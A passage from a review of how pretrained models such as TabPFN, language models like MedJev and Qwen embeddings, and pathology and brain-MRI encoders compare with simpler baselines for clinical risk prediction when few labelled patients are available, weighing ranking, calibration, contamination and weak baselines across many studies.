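| CatBoost | 0.755 | 0.157 | 0.013 |
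| XGBoost | 0.740 | 0.165 | 0.031 |
| Random forest | 0.731 | 0.168 | 0.034 |
| LightGBM | 0.729 | 0.170 | 0.022 |

No family ranked the women significantly better than logistic regression. TabPFN's lead was 0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.016. When Wu and Wang repeated the cross-validation ten times with new splits, the average lead was 0.010, which could still be due to chance.

A different kind of pretraining, in which a network first learned to fill in hidden entries in the women's own records, changed the AUROC by −0.006, a difference that could also be due to chance. A network can apparently learn little from a few hundred rows before it is trained on the outcomes.

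The evidence on calibration slightly favours TabPFN. Its Brier score was 0.007 lower than that of logistic regression, and the interval excluded zero. The difference in ECE is less convincing, because even a perfectly calibrated model would typically score 0.02 to 0.03 with this many women. Wu and Wang calculated both measures after recalibrating every model using only the training data. The regression needed this step because they had fitted it with extra weight on the women with CIN2+, which makes the raw risks too high. The results therefore do not show whether TabPFN's risks are accurate without recalibration.

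The model with the better Brier score did not lead to better decisions at every threshold either. Wu and Wang calculated net benefit, the share of women correctly referred minus a penalty for unnecessary referrals. At a risk threshold of 20%, four unnecessary referrals cancel out one detected case. Logistic regression's net benefit was 0.015 higher at this threshold, equivalent to detecting 15 more cases per 1,000 women with the same number of unnecessary referrals. At thresholds of 10% and 30%, the two models did not differ.

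### More patients or better information

Wu and Wang also found that logistic regression's AUROC rose by only 0.016 when the training set grew from 281 women (about 77 with CIN2+) to 703 (about 194 with CIN2+). They did not measure this curve for TabPFN, so its lead might have been larger at 281. But logistic regression with 281 women already came close to its result with 703, which left little room for a method to help by needing fewer labels.

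Removing the clinician's verdict had a much larger effect, lowering the AUROC in all ten model families by between 0.041 and 0.072. Logistic regression lost 0.069, about 17 times TabPFN's lead over it with the verdict included. Without the verdict, that lead grew to 0.015 (interval −0.001 to 0.032). TabPFN may help more when no single predictor dominates, though the change in its lead could be due to chance.

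A model that relies on the clinician's verdict partly repeats what the clinician already knows. Wu and Wang therefore also tested whether models that weren't given the verdict could identify cases the clinician had missed. The clinician had judged 682 women negative, and 120 of them had CIN2+. Re-examining the 20% of these women with the highest risk predicted by logistic regression would find 41 of the 120 missed cases, compared with 24 if the same number of women were chosen at random. Across the ten model families, the share of missed cases found ranged only from 29% to 35%.

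The external test included 103 women from two other institutions, 34 of whom had CIN2+. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.710, but the interval was wide (0.600 to 0.820) because there were so few events. Wu and Wang did not test TabPFN on this group.

### Where TabPFN leads, and where it falls behind

The best clinical evidence that TabPFN helps when labels are few comes from Pham and colleagues. On 12 small to medium-sized public clinical tables, TabPFN version 2 and its relatives were among the highest-ranked methods by AUROC. Pham and colleagues then drew training sets of 1,000 to 50,000 patients from two intensive-care databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU, to predict infections such as sepsis. The TabPFN family had the highest AUPRC at about 1,000 patients, but neural networks trained from scratch overtook it above about 10,000.

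TabPFN's lead at 1,000 patients is more impressive than it sounds because it was compared with the best conventional model and the best neural network at each size, and most of these rivals had 30 rounds of tuning. It faced the same disadvantage in the twelve clinical tasks. But 1,000 patients was the smallest size tested, so the results don't cover a hospital with 300. Pham and colleagues measured AUROC and AUPRC, but not calibration.

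They also widened the tables from 10 to 500 columns, adding the most informative columns first. TabPFN lost more and more ground as they added the less useful columns, while the best conventional models held steady from about 200 columns. This seems to contradict Hollmann and colleagues, who found TabPFN very robust to useless columns, but they made those columns by shuffling real ones, which produces pure noise. Hospital columns are often nearly empty or overlap with each other, which may make them harder to ignore. A hospital using an older version would be wise to select a modest number of columns first. The current version may cope better because Prior Labs included more wide tables in its simulated training data.

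The evidence against TabPFN is weaker for rare outcomes. Pham and colleagues kept the training set at 10,000 patients and reduced the number of cases from about 1,670 to about 20, and every method got worse. The TabPFN models they tested were variants that look up the 1,024 most similar patients for each prediction instead of reading the whole table. With 20 cases among 10,000 patients, 1,024 patients chosen at random would include only about two cases, so these variants often have almost no cases to learn from. The best conventional model also got much worse once there were more than 50 non-cases per case.

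TabPFN was used to predict a rare outcome in a private hospital dataset, infection with a type of antibiotic-resistant gut bacteria. Its AUROC was 0.719, compared with 0.755 for XGBoost and 0.645 for CatBoost, but each model's AUROC varied by 0.04 to 0.08 across repeated runs. Its AUPRC was also lower than XGBoost's (0.022 versus 0.036). A lookup variant that Pham's team had trained to identify which patients are similar for this outcome had the best AUPRC, 0.232.

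### The same pattern in later versions

*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports a similar split between small tables and intensive-care databases with version 3. Higher scores are better.

| Table | TabPFN-3 | XGBoost | LightGBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.842 | 0.828 | 0.819 |
| Heart disease | 0.901 | 0.885 | 0.880 |
| Breast cancer | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.990 |
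| SUPPORT2 | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| MIMIC | 0.792 | 0.819 | 0.817 |
| eICU | 0.759 | 0.792 | 0.789 |

The leads on the diabetes and heart tables are smaller than the spread between runs (0.01 to 0.04), so neither is reliable alone. The losses on the two intensive-care databases are larger than the spread, and upgrading from version 2 to version 3 evidently did not remove this weakness.

Brima and Atemkeng (2026), in *An empirical study of machine learning robustness and scalability*, drew seven tasks from about 425,000 emergency visits and 200,000 intensive-care stays. TabPFN 2.6 and TabICL had the best average ranks on the emergency data, while XGBoost led consistently on the intensive-care data, eICU. The models were ranked by macro F1, which combines precision and recall at a single cut-off and averages the result over the possible outcomes, so it does not measure how accurate the predicted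 risks are. Still, TabPFN can evidently do well on some very large clinical databases, so its difficulty with eICU seems to come from something other than size.

### Ninety-four sudden deaths

An apparent advantage in a small sample can disappear on independent data. *Validation of accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Tran, 2025) compared TabPFN with a random forest, XGBoost and CatBoost on data from 992 patients with chronic heart failure, 94 of whom died suddenly. TabPFN should help with datasets of roughly this size, and in cross-validation it ranked patients significantly better than the other three models. On an independent test set, all four models performed close to chance and their order was reversed.

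The test set was probably too small to show which model was best. If it held a fifth of the patients, it contained about 19 sudden deaths, and an AUROC near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.07. A model with a true AUROC of 0.60 could easily have looked no better than chance. But the result does not support the claim that pretraining can make up for having only 94 events in a dataset, and the cross-validation lead would have been misleading if Tran had not also evaluated the models on a test set.

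Tran also balanced the training data for the three other models with SMOTE, which creates extra cases by interpolating between real ones, but gave TabPFN the data almost unprocessed. Unless corrected for, this balancing would put the other models at a disadvantage in any comparison of calibration. The study did not include logistic regression, the baseline that did best against TabPFN in the colposcopy clinic.

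### Adding synthetic patients

A developer with few labelled patients might add artificial patient records to the training data. In *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data*, Huet-Dastarac, Dankar and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 health datasets with training sets of 50 or 350 patients. They used four conventional generators, which learn the patterns in a table and produce artificial rows, and three language models that generate new patient records column by column. They then trained LightGBM, language models and TabPFN version 2 on the enlarged tables.

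TabPFN with added records had a significantly higher AUROC than the other classifiers. But the synthetic patients contributed little, because redrawing the real patients at random, so that some appeared several times, helped TabPFN about as much as any generator. The generators tended to overfit, which is unsurprising with only 50 patients to learn from. Records written by a language model were no more useful to TabPFN than copies of real ones, although a language model could in principle add medical knowledge from its training.

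Huet-Dastarac and colleagues attribute the gain to the larger sample, but copied patients add no information. More likely, the longer table outweighs the prior assumptions the network learned from simulated data. Suppose 2 of 50 patients have the outcome and the network initially treats every event rate as equally likely. Its estimate is then 3/52, or 5.8%. If each patient appears ten times in the table, the estimate becomes 21/502, or 4.2%, which is closer to the 4% in the sample.

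Copying therefore gives the sample more weight in the network's predictions. This helps if the predicted risks were not extreme enough, as TabPFN-3.5's tended to be in Ebrahim's small simulated samples. If they were already about right, copying would make them too extreme, much as overfitting does. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues report "significantly higher" ICI scores for TabPFN and count this in its favour, although a higher ICI normally means worse calibration. Anyone who follows their advice to resample should check the calibration slope on patients who were not copied.

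The comparison of classifiers also has a weak baseline. LightGBM was the only classifier without pretraining, and with 50 patients its default minimum of 20 per leaf would limit each tree to one split. Penalised logistic regression would have been a stronger baseline.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The choice of baseline can determine whether a pretrained model appears better, even when the patients are the same. Among the 879 women in the colposcopy clinic, TabPFN's lead in AUROC was 0.032 over LightGBM, 0.006 over CatBoost and 0.004 over logistic regression. A comparison with LightGBM alone would have suggested a clear success for pretraining, even though TabPFN practically tied with CatBoost, which also builds boosted trees.

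Part of this difference comes from tuning. Wu and Wang tuned nothing, which favours methods with good default settings, such as TabPFN. Boosted trees usually need smaller trees and slower learning when patients are few. Shaktah and colleagues tried 50 random settings per task for each competing method, and their boosted trees did better against TabPFN than Wu and Wang's did. But more tuning doesn't always help a small hospital, because it has to choose the settings using the same few patients.

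Researchers also handled missing values in different ways. In hospital data, a missing test result is often informative. Shaktah's team replaced missing numbers with −9. A tree can separate −9 from all the real values with one split, but a logistic regression treats it as an extremely low measurement, which distorts the coefficient. This may be one reason logistic regression never came first in their tasks. TabPFN has its own marker for empty cells, but it can't use that marker if they are filled with −9. Pham and colleagues filled in the average value on their public tables, which removes the information that a test was never done. The colposcopy data had only nine missing values, so this was hardly a problem there.

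Small test sets make these comparisons much noisier. With 242 events, the interval around TabPFN's lead over logistic regression extended 0.012 to either side. With 30 events and the same event rate, it would extend about 0.034. Most of the differences in these studies are below 0.02, so a comparison on a single hospital's data will often rank the wrong model first. If the methods perform similarly and the test sets are small, we would expect studies to split roughly evenly over which method is better, as the 21 earlier studies did.

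The same model can give different results when it is refitted on the same patients. When Wu and Wang refitted their five neural-network families, including TabPFN, on different hardware, the AUROCs changed by −0.019 to +0.004, and individual women's predicted risks changed by as much as 31 percentage points. They reran logistic regression and the tree-based models on the original type of processor and got exactly the same results as before.

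## Language models given few or no labelled patients

Unlike TabPFN, language models learn medical facts from textbooks, research papers and case reports during pretraining, so they might be able to rank patients by risk with few or no labels. How well this works depends on the model and how a developer uses it.

### One patient, three uses

In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) include the record of an invented 81-year-old woman 24 hours after an emergency admission. She has heart failure and severe chronic kidney disease. She is in intensive care with a mean blood pressure of 58 and a high lactate of 5.2, and is receiving an infusion of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. The task is to predict whether she will die before leaving hospital.

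A developer can prompt a language model to predict a patient's outcome without using any labelled patients, or can add a few example cases with their correct answers to the prompt. The prompt contains the patient's record, the question and two possible answers, each labelled with a letter. The model computes a score for every word or piece of a word that could come next, and the software converts the scores of the two letters into a probability. For example, MedJev, a model built by Lee and colleagues, estimated one patient's risk of death at 86%.

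Fine-tuning uses the same kind of text but needs records from past patients with known outcomes. The developer uses these records to adjust the model's weights, often by low-rank adaptation. The adjusted model then estimates the woman's risk from her record.

A developer can also use a language model only to represent the record. An embedding model is a language model adapted to summarise a whole text, here a patient's record, as a list of numbers (4,096 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B). The developer then fits a linear probe to the labelled patients' lists. The method is the same as with a record model, except that the embedding model reads descriptions instead of codes.

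### Asking for a risk without labels

*Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (Gupta, Delaney and Russo, 2026) compared Mistral-7B, a small model from 2024, with trained models at predicting four outcomes in MIMIC-IV. Asking Mistral-7B direct questions worked badly.

| AUROC | Death in intensive care | Return to intensive care | Death in hospital | Readmission within 30 days |
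| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, no labels | 0.559 | 0.539 | 0.627 | 0.528 |
| Linear probe on Mistral-7B | 0.778 | 0.718 | 0.848 | 0.703 |
| XGBoost on code counts | 0.817 | 0.713 | 0.868 | 0.742 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.775 |
| Fine-tuned, descriptions scrambled | 0.791 | 0.705 | 0.869 | 0.728 |

The trained models used 75,000 to 426,000 labelled stays, so their scores don't show what a small hospital could achieve. Before fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model had also trained on unlabelled records from about 292,000 patients.

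To test where the fine-tuned model's advantage came from, Gupta and colleagues swapped the descriptions of events within each patient's record, so that the text still looked medical but no longer matched what had happened. The AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.10, roughly to the level of XGBoost. Scrambling also destroys real information about the patient, so a cleaner test replaced each description with a meaningless but consistent identifier. The AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.12, which shows that the meaning of the words helped even with a very large labelled sample.

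Without labels, MedJev ranked patients much better, with an AUROC of 0.926 for death in hospital. This was partly because its task was easier. Lee and colleagues made the prediction after 24 hours in hospital, when many test results are available, while Gupta and colleagues made it on admission. On Lee's task, XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.902 with at most 1,000 labelled admissions, higher than Gupta's XGBoost achieved with about 280,000.

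Performance without labels also depends on the choice of model. MedJev is derived from Qwen3.5-9B, a general model from 2026 that is small enough to run on a laptop. On Lee's mortality task, Qwen3.5-9B itself had an AUROC of 0.899 without labels, compared with 0.711 for the 2-billion-parameter model from the same family. Neither study tested the largest current models, which might do better.

### How many labels MedJev replaces

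Lee and colleagues trained XGBoost and a logistic regression on word frequencies with 25 to 1,000 labelled examples, and checked how many either needed to match MedJev. The last column below is the number of labels multiplied by the event rate.

| Outcome | MedJev, no labels (AUROC) | XGBoost, up to 1,000 labels (AUROC) | Labels needed to match MedJev | Events among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
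| Admission, predicted 2 hours after arrival in emergency | 0.742 | 0.824 | about 100 | 47 |
| Admission, predicted at emergency triage | 0.745 | 0.809 | about 200 | 74 |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 0.688 | 0.719 | about 200 | 43 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.671 | 0.684 | about 1,000 | 200 |
| Death in hospital | 0.926 | 0.902 | more than 1,000 | more than 22 |

For long stays, the logistic regression caught up, eventually reaching 0.734. Lee and colleagues suggest that admission and length of stay depend on local policy and available beds, which a general model has no information about, while death depends mainly on how ill the patient is. That is plausible, but the trained models also had very few deaths to learn from in the mortality task.

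For the emergency outcomes, MedJev saves a hospital only 100 or 200 labels, which the hospital's database could supply within days. Saving labels would matter more for rare outcomes, but the evidence for those is weaker. MedJev's lead over XGBoost on mortality was 0.023 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.054), so it could be due to chance.

MedJev may also have trained on data used to test it, a problem called contamination. Lee and colleagues adapted it on clinical notes from MIMIC-IV, and the test patients came from the same database. They do not report removing those patients' notes, and discharge summaries normally make clear whether a patient died. Contamination probably doesn't explain most of the result, since Qwen3.5-9B had an AUROC of 0.899 without this adaptation. It could explain the remaining 0.027, which is more than MedJev's lead over XGBoost.

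### What 50 labels did for the predicted risks

MedJev's average predicted risk of death was 31%, but only 2.6% of the patients died, and its ECE was 0.286. Subtracting about 2.8 from every patient's predicted log-odds would roughly close the gap between the average predicted risk and the death rate. It would also lower the 81-year-old woman's predicted risk from 86% to about 27%.

On medical exam questions, the same model's probabilities were fairly accurate, with an ECE between 0.03 and 0.06. A patient's risk of death, unlike the probability that an exam answer is correct, depends on the hospital's death rate, which the prompt did not include.

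Lee and colleagues recalibrated MedJev by fitting the usual intercept and slope to labelled patients. With 50 labelled patients, the ECE for death in hospital fell from 0.286 to about 0.03. Predicting a risk of zero for every patient would do about as well, with an ECE of 0.026. A sample of 50 admissions contains about one death on average, and about a third of such samples contain none. The 50 labels corrected a large overestimate of risk, but they are too few to check whether a predicted risk of 27% is right.

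With 200 labels, the ECE ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across the yes-or-no outcomes. The ECE of 0.007 for mortality, given in the abstract alongside a budget of 50 to 200 labels, is below this range, so it must come from a larger sample.

### Ten solved cases in the prompt

In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, both from 2024, a prompt containing 10, 20 or 50 labelled patients, followed by the patient whose outcome they wanted to predict. They compared these models with logistic regression, random forests, LightGBM, TabPFN and TabICL, trained on the same labelled patients. For each sample size, they drew nine training samples and tested on 400 other patients.

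The evaluation used datasets that appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which their pretraining text ends (October 2023 for GPT-4o and December 2023 for Llama). Many clinical studies publish their patient tables online, where developers may collect them as training text. A model that has memorised such a table could recall a test patient's outcome instead of predicting it, and its score would not apply to a hospital's own patients.

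| Dataset | Published | Patients (with outcome) | Language models clearly ahead of every rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death within 30 days of sepsis | January 2024 | 1,205 (191) | with 10 and 20 patients |
| Subtype of acute leukaemia | May 2024 | 584 (72) | with 10 patients |
| Spread of gastric cancer to lymph nodes | March 2025 | 462 (258) | with 10 and 20 patients |

With 10 labelled patients, the language models had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.94, about what the conventional methods achieved with 50. Their clear lead over all other methods had disappeared by 20 patients for leukaemia and by 50 for the other two datasets. The advantage therefore applies to samples much smaller than the few hundred patients that many hospitals have.

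The language models outperformed the competing methods because of their medical knowledge. They did no better than those methods when Bigan and Dufour replaced the names of the measurements with codes such as C0 and C1, rescaled the values and removed the description of the disease. This test alone could not rule out contamination, because the same changes would also make a memorised table harder to recall. The data's publication dates are better evidence against contamination, though the sepsis data appeared only a month after Llama's training cutoff.

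It's unclear how much the 10 labelled patients contributed, because the study did not test a prompt with no labelled patients. The sepsis sample of 10 contains only one or two deaths, from which any method can learn very little. The language models' results also varied much less between training samples than the rivals' results, which suggests that the language models relied mainly on prior knowledge. If so, a published severity score applied without local labels would be a natural comparison, but the study did not include one.

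The raw probabilities were again unusable as risks, since most were close to 0 or 1. Bigan and Dufour corrected them using the same 10 to 50 patients, and beta calibration, which is more flexible than the usual intercept and slope correction, gave the best results. After correction, the Brier scores were comparable to those of the best conventional models. However, the calibration curves still differed considerably between training samples, so a hospital with a single sample could not rely on the risks being accurate. Bigan and Dufour did not correct the conventional models in this way, which makes the comparison of risks somewhat unfair to those models. Both researchers hold shares in TinyPred, a company that develops prediction models.

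### Language models as record encoders

Using a language model to represent records works better once there are more than a handful of labels. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026) tested this on EHRSHOT, the Stanford benchmark, in *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*. They wrote each patient's history as a list of code descriptions, keeping only the most recent occurrence of each code and including values and units where available. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, released in 2025, converted each list into a numerical vector for a logistic regression.

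They also built a stronger baseline than the original benchmark had, by giving boosted trees test values and the timing of events as well as code counts.

| AUROC with all training labels | Hospital operations | Lab results | New diagnoses | Chest X-ray findings | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.797 | 0.842 | 0.714 | 0.722 | 0.769 |
| CLMBR-T-base | 0.824 | 0.832 | 0.707 | 0.713 | 0.769 |
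| Both together | 0.821 | 0.864 | 0.736 | 0.731 | 0.788 |
| Boosted trees, richer inputs | 0.824 | 0.841 | 0.758 | 0.686 | 0.777 |

On EHRSHOT's hospital operations tasks, CLMBR-T-base seemed clearly better than the original boosted trees, which had an AUROC of 0.774. Boosted trees given the richer inputs have the same AUROC as CLMBR-T-base, so its advantage with the full training set came from a weak baseline.

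Pretraining still helped when labels were few. With 8 cases and 8 non-cases for training, the language model was significantly better than the richer boosted trees on 8 of the 15 tasks and worse on none. With 64 of each, it was better on one task and worse on two. The trees often matched or overtook both pretrained models at 64 or 128 cases. The earlier EHRSHOT comparison found a crossover at about the same number of cases for new diagnoses.

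The language model and CLMBR-T-base differed little in ranking. The published article misreported some of the few-label results, which the *Author Correction* by Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026) corrects. With 8 cases, the language model was significantly better on four tasks and worse on one. With 64, it was better on three and worse on two. Most tasks showed no clear difference. But encoding the whole benchmark took CLMBR-T-base six minutes and the language model almost 22 hours.

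Hegselmann and colleagues also compared all three uses of a language model on these records. Qwen3-8B, a text-generating model from the same family, averaged an AUROC of 0.611 when prompted without any labelled cases. Adding labelled cases to the prompt raised this to 0.636 at best, and using more than two did not help further. The table gives the results of training with more labels. Both fine-tuned models used low-rank adaptation.

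| Cases used for training (with as many non-cases) | Fine-tuned text-generating model | Fine-tuned embedding model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.632 | 0.573 |
| 64 | 0.708 | 0.691 |
| 128 | 0.719 | 0.717 |

With 128 cases, a logistic regression on embeddings from the unaltered model scored 0.733, higher than either fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning took far more computation, and the researchers could search only a limited range of settings. For a hospital with a few hundred labelled patients, these results favour leaving the language model's weights unchanged.

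### UK Biobank and unfamiliar codes

Hegselmann and colleagues repeated the comparison on 387,464 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They predicted death, hospital admission and the onset of 23 diseases within a year. With all labels, the average AUROC was 0.751 for the language model, 0.736 for CLMBR-T-base and 0.708 for boosted trees.

CLMBR-T-base was at a disadvantage because it can use only codes from its Stanford training data. The researchers could translate only 16% of the Biobank's codes into codes it could use, and these covered a quarter of the recorded events. A language model can use any code that has a description. Restricting the language model to the same translated codes lowered its AUROC to 0.743, so about half of its lead over CLMBR-T-base came from the additional codes.

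The boosted trees' result is harder to interpret, because they caught up on EHRSHOT as labels were added but fell further behind in UK Biobank. There, the language model was significantly better than the trees on 2 of 25 tasks with 8 cases, and on 8 of 25 with all the data. Hegselmann and colleagues suspect that the trees handled the very rare outcomes badly, which the samples with few labels would have hidden because they were balanced. If so, the trees scored low more because of how they were trained than because the code counts lacked information.

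### Pancreatic cancer: 199 cases

*Disease Risk Prediction Using Structured EHR Data* (2026) compared fine-tuned language models with fine-tuned clinical record models on 3,810 patients, 199 of whom had pancreatic cancer. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from 2024, had an AUROC of 0.861, and Med-BERT, an older clinical record model, had 0.853. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

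Med-BERT had a higher AUPRC (0.559 against 0.411, p = 0.001) at an event rate of about 5%. Its highest-risk group contained fewer false alarms, which would matter to a hospital that can scan only the few patients at highest risk.

Simple classifiers using representations from language models did better than either fine-tuned model. Representations from Qwen3 gave an AUROC above 0.90, and those from GPT-OSS 20B, a 2025 model, gave an AUPRC of up to 0.66. These best scores come from two different language models, so a developer who had to choose one in advance should expect somewhat lower scores. In cohorts of more than 30,000 patients, fine-tuned clinical models beat fine-tuned language models by less than 0.01 in AUROC.

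The comparison included only pretrained models, so it doesn't show whether a simple baseline would have done as well. On EHRSHOT's own pancreatic cancer task, logistic regression on code counts had an AUROC of 0.856, about the same as the two fine-tuned models here. The patients were selected slightly differently, so the scores are only roughly comparable. The study measured AUROC and AUPRC but not calibration.

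### Simple counts against written summaries

*Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) found little benefit from a more elaborate use of language models. Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-14B, both from 2024, summarised each patient's record for the outcome being predicted. A smaller language model, trained on the labels, then predicted the outcome from the summary.

The simple alternative grouped diagnoses and drugs into 388 categories and counted each one separately for the past year and for all earlier years. LightGBM or TabPFN then made predictions from the resulting 776 counts. On eight EHRSHOT tasks, using only each patient's earliest label, the counts gave the best AUROC on five, the summaries on three and CLMBR-T-base on none. With each patient's latest label instead, the counts were best on four of seven tasks, the summaries on two and CLMBR-T-base on one.

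Some of these wins may be due to chance, and the study compared the best variant of each approach. It used the full training sets, so it doesn't contradict the language models' advantage with eight cases. It supports the finding that well-built counts are hard to outperform once a hospital has as much data as EHRSHOT.

### A baseline that was too good

In *LLM is Not All You Need*, Raval, Pandit and Upadhyay (2026) draw the most negative conclusion about language models. One of their four tasks was to identify diabetes from eight measurements, including blood glucose. LightGBM classified 99.8% of the test patients correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model asked directly, classified 42% correctly, which is lower than the share it would have got right by labelling every patient healthy.

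The boosted trees' near-perfect score is suspicious. Logistic regression was only 77% accurate on the same data, and eight measurements should not predict diabetes well enough for boosted trees to make almost no errors. The table has 2,768 records, but the well-known original from the same American institute has only 768 women, so the larger version probably contains copies. If the same woman is in both the training and test sets, boosted trees can memorise her outcome, which a logistic regression with nine coefficients is too simple to do. Such overlap is leakage, and Raval and colleagues acknowledge "possible data leaking".

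Gemini's AUROC of 0.49 is also suspicious. It is no better than guessing, and ranking the patients by glucose alone should do better. The cause may be the prompt or how the software processed the answers. In another task, on types of depression, the paper reports 12 categories, but the prompt allowed only the digits 0 to 9. The conventional models were again almost perfect, with accuracies of 97% and 99%.

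Raval and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a very small model from 2025, on 2,214 of the diabetes records. After one pass through the data, it classified 67% of the test patients correctly, mostly by labelling them healthy. After ten passes, its accuracy rose to 83%, higher than that of logistic regression, but its AUROC was still lower (0.80 against 0.84). If the test set does contain copies of training patients, some of this improvement may come from memorisation.

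## Experiments on medical images with few labelled cases

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size most image encoders accept, contains 150,528 numbers, compared with 15 columns in the table from the colposcopy clinic. At about 85 patients per coefficient, an unpenalised logistic regression on the pixels would need nearly 13 million patients. It would still predict badly, because a single pixel carries almost no information without its neighbours.

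Pretraining should reduce the need for labels more with images than with clinical tables, because the columns of a table, such as age and lactate, are already meaningful measurements. A network trained on images from scratch must learn from the labelled cases both what a cell nucleus looks like and which nuclei suggest cancer. A pretrained encoder has already learned to recognise such features from unlabelled images. UNI, for example, learned from about 100 million tiles (small squares cut from tissue slides) and turns each new tile into 1,024 numbers. The hospital then needs labelled cases only to learn how those numbers relate to the diagnosis.

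The simple baseline for pretrained encoders also changes, usually to a convolutional network trained from scratch, because researchers don't expect logistic regression on raw pixels to work. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so it can recognise a pattern wherever it appears.

### Training in India, testing in Denmark

The FOMO25 challenge tested pretrained models for brain MRI with very few labels. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 19 models from 16 teams. The teams pretrained ten of the models on the same 60,529 unlabelled scans and the other nine on data they chose themselves.

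Each team then fine-tuned its model on 21 patients to detect infarcts (brain tissue killed by a blocked artery), 23 to outline meningiomas and 200 to estimate age. The training patients for the first two tasks came from India and those for age estimation came from Boston, while all the test patients were in Denmark. The organisers also trained networks without pretraining, once on the same patients and once on a separate set of 25 to 200 Danish patients per task.

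| Task | Best pretrained model | No pretraining, same patients | No pretraining, Danish patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infarct (AUROC) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Meningioma outline (Dice overlap, 0 to 1) | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Age (average error in years) | 11.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |

Across the three tasks, 16 of the 19 pretrained models ranked above the networks trained on the same patients. The top-ranked model overall also ranked significantly above the networks trained on Danish patients, so the benefit of pretraining outweighed the disadvantage of using patients from another continent.

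A hospital that adopted one of these models would probably see a smaller gain than the table suggests, because each row shows whichever of ten models scored best on the test set. The model that was best at detecting infarcts almost completely failed to outline meningiomas, with a Dice overlap of 0.003. Across all 19 models, the median AUROC for infarcts was 0.64, and six models scored below the network without pretraining, which scored 0.58. With 320 test patients, these scores have a standard error of about 0.03.

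The teams also had some help from labelled Danish patients, because they could submit as often as they liked to a validation leaderboard scored on those patients. The infarct baseline was a network with 90 million parameters trained on 21 patients, and a smaller network might have been harder to beat. The challenge did not score calibration.

### One slide per diagnosis

Sarcomas make up less than 2% of cancers, so few hospitals can collect many examples of each type. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on one, two, four, six or eight slides per diagnosis to distinguish 14 types of soft-tissue tumour. They compared six pathology models with ResNet50, an older convolutional network.

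With one slide per diagnosis, or 14 slides in total, the pathology model TITAN classified more than 75% of the test slides correctly. Guessing would get about 7% right. With eight slides per diagnosis, most of the six pathology models exceeded 80%. All six did better than ResNet50 in these small samples.

TITAN condenses a whole slide into one list of numbers, which a logistic regression uses to classify the slide. Four of the other pathology models describe only single tiles, so their classifiers also have to learn from the labels which of up to 500 tiles matter. This difference may explain part of TITAN's lead with one slide, but not all of it, because another whole-slide model with the same kind of logistic regression did much worse.

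The advantage of pathology pretraining shrank with more labels but did not disappear. With 835 training slides, the average accuracy per diagnosis was 0.82 for ResNet50 and 0.88 to 0.94 for the pathology models. On slides mostly stained at other hospitals, accuracy fell to 0.47 for ResNet50 and to between 0.74 and 0.87 for the pathology models.

It's not entirely clear how ResNet50 was trained. Chai and colleagues describe it as trained directly on the slides, but they also list it among the models that supplied ready-made tile features, which usually means a network pretrained on everyday photographs. Either way, the comparison shows the value of pretraining on pathology images for accuracy, though it didn't cover calibration.

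### Cell images and a late crossing

Learning curves can cross with images too, but in one study they crossed at thousands of examples per class, compared with about 64 cases in the Stanford health records. In *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis*, Kagiyama, Nagasaka and colleagues (2026) trained eight networks from scratch to classify images of single cells and compared them with three pretrained encoders. The images were only 40 by 40 pixels and came from 303 patients with colorectal cancer.

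With up to 512 cells per class, the pretrained encoders did better than the networks trained from scratch. UNI with its last block fine-tuned had a macro F1 above 0.8, far higher than any of those networks. At 4,096 cells per class, a small vision transformer designed for these tiny images and trained from scratch reached 0.92, compared with 0.78 for UNI. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. The other seven networks trained from scratch reached only 0.40 to 0.61, so a developer who had tried only standard designs would have concluded that pretraining was still better.

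The exact sample size at which the small transformer overtakes fine-tuned UNI is uncertain. The transformer is clearly ahead at 4,096 cells in the results table, but Kagiyama and colleagues write that it only approaches UNI there and decisively passes it at 8,192. The set of cell types also changed with the sample size, because they dropped types with too few examples.

Two features of the study favoured training from scratch. The pretrained encoders take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the researchers had to enlarge each cell image more than fivefold. They also split the data by cell, not by patient, so a network could learn how a patient's tissue looked and score better on that patient's cells in the test set. One pretrained encoder had a macro F1 of 0.01 as a linear probe, which looks more like a technical fault than a fair result.

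For a small hospital, whether the labelled cases are cells or patients matters more than the crossing point. A single slide contains thousands of cells, so 4,096 labelled cells may come from very few patients. An expert has to spend time labelling them, but the hospital doesn't need thousands of patients with the disease.

### A simple network that kept up

The strongest evidence against pretrained image models comes from *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which introduces one such model, Neuro-JEPA, pretrained on 1.55 million brain MRI scans. The paper compares Neuro-JEPA and three existing pretrained models with a simple convolutional network trained from scratch for each task. The 41 comparisons covered conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, autism and stroke. Each included between 92 and 3,841 patients,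 with 60% used for training.

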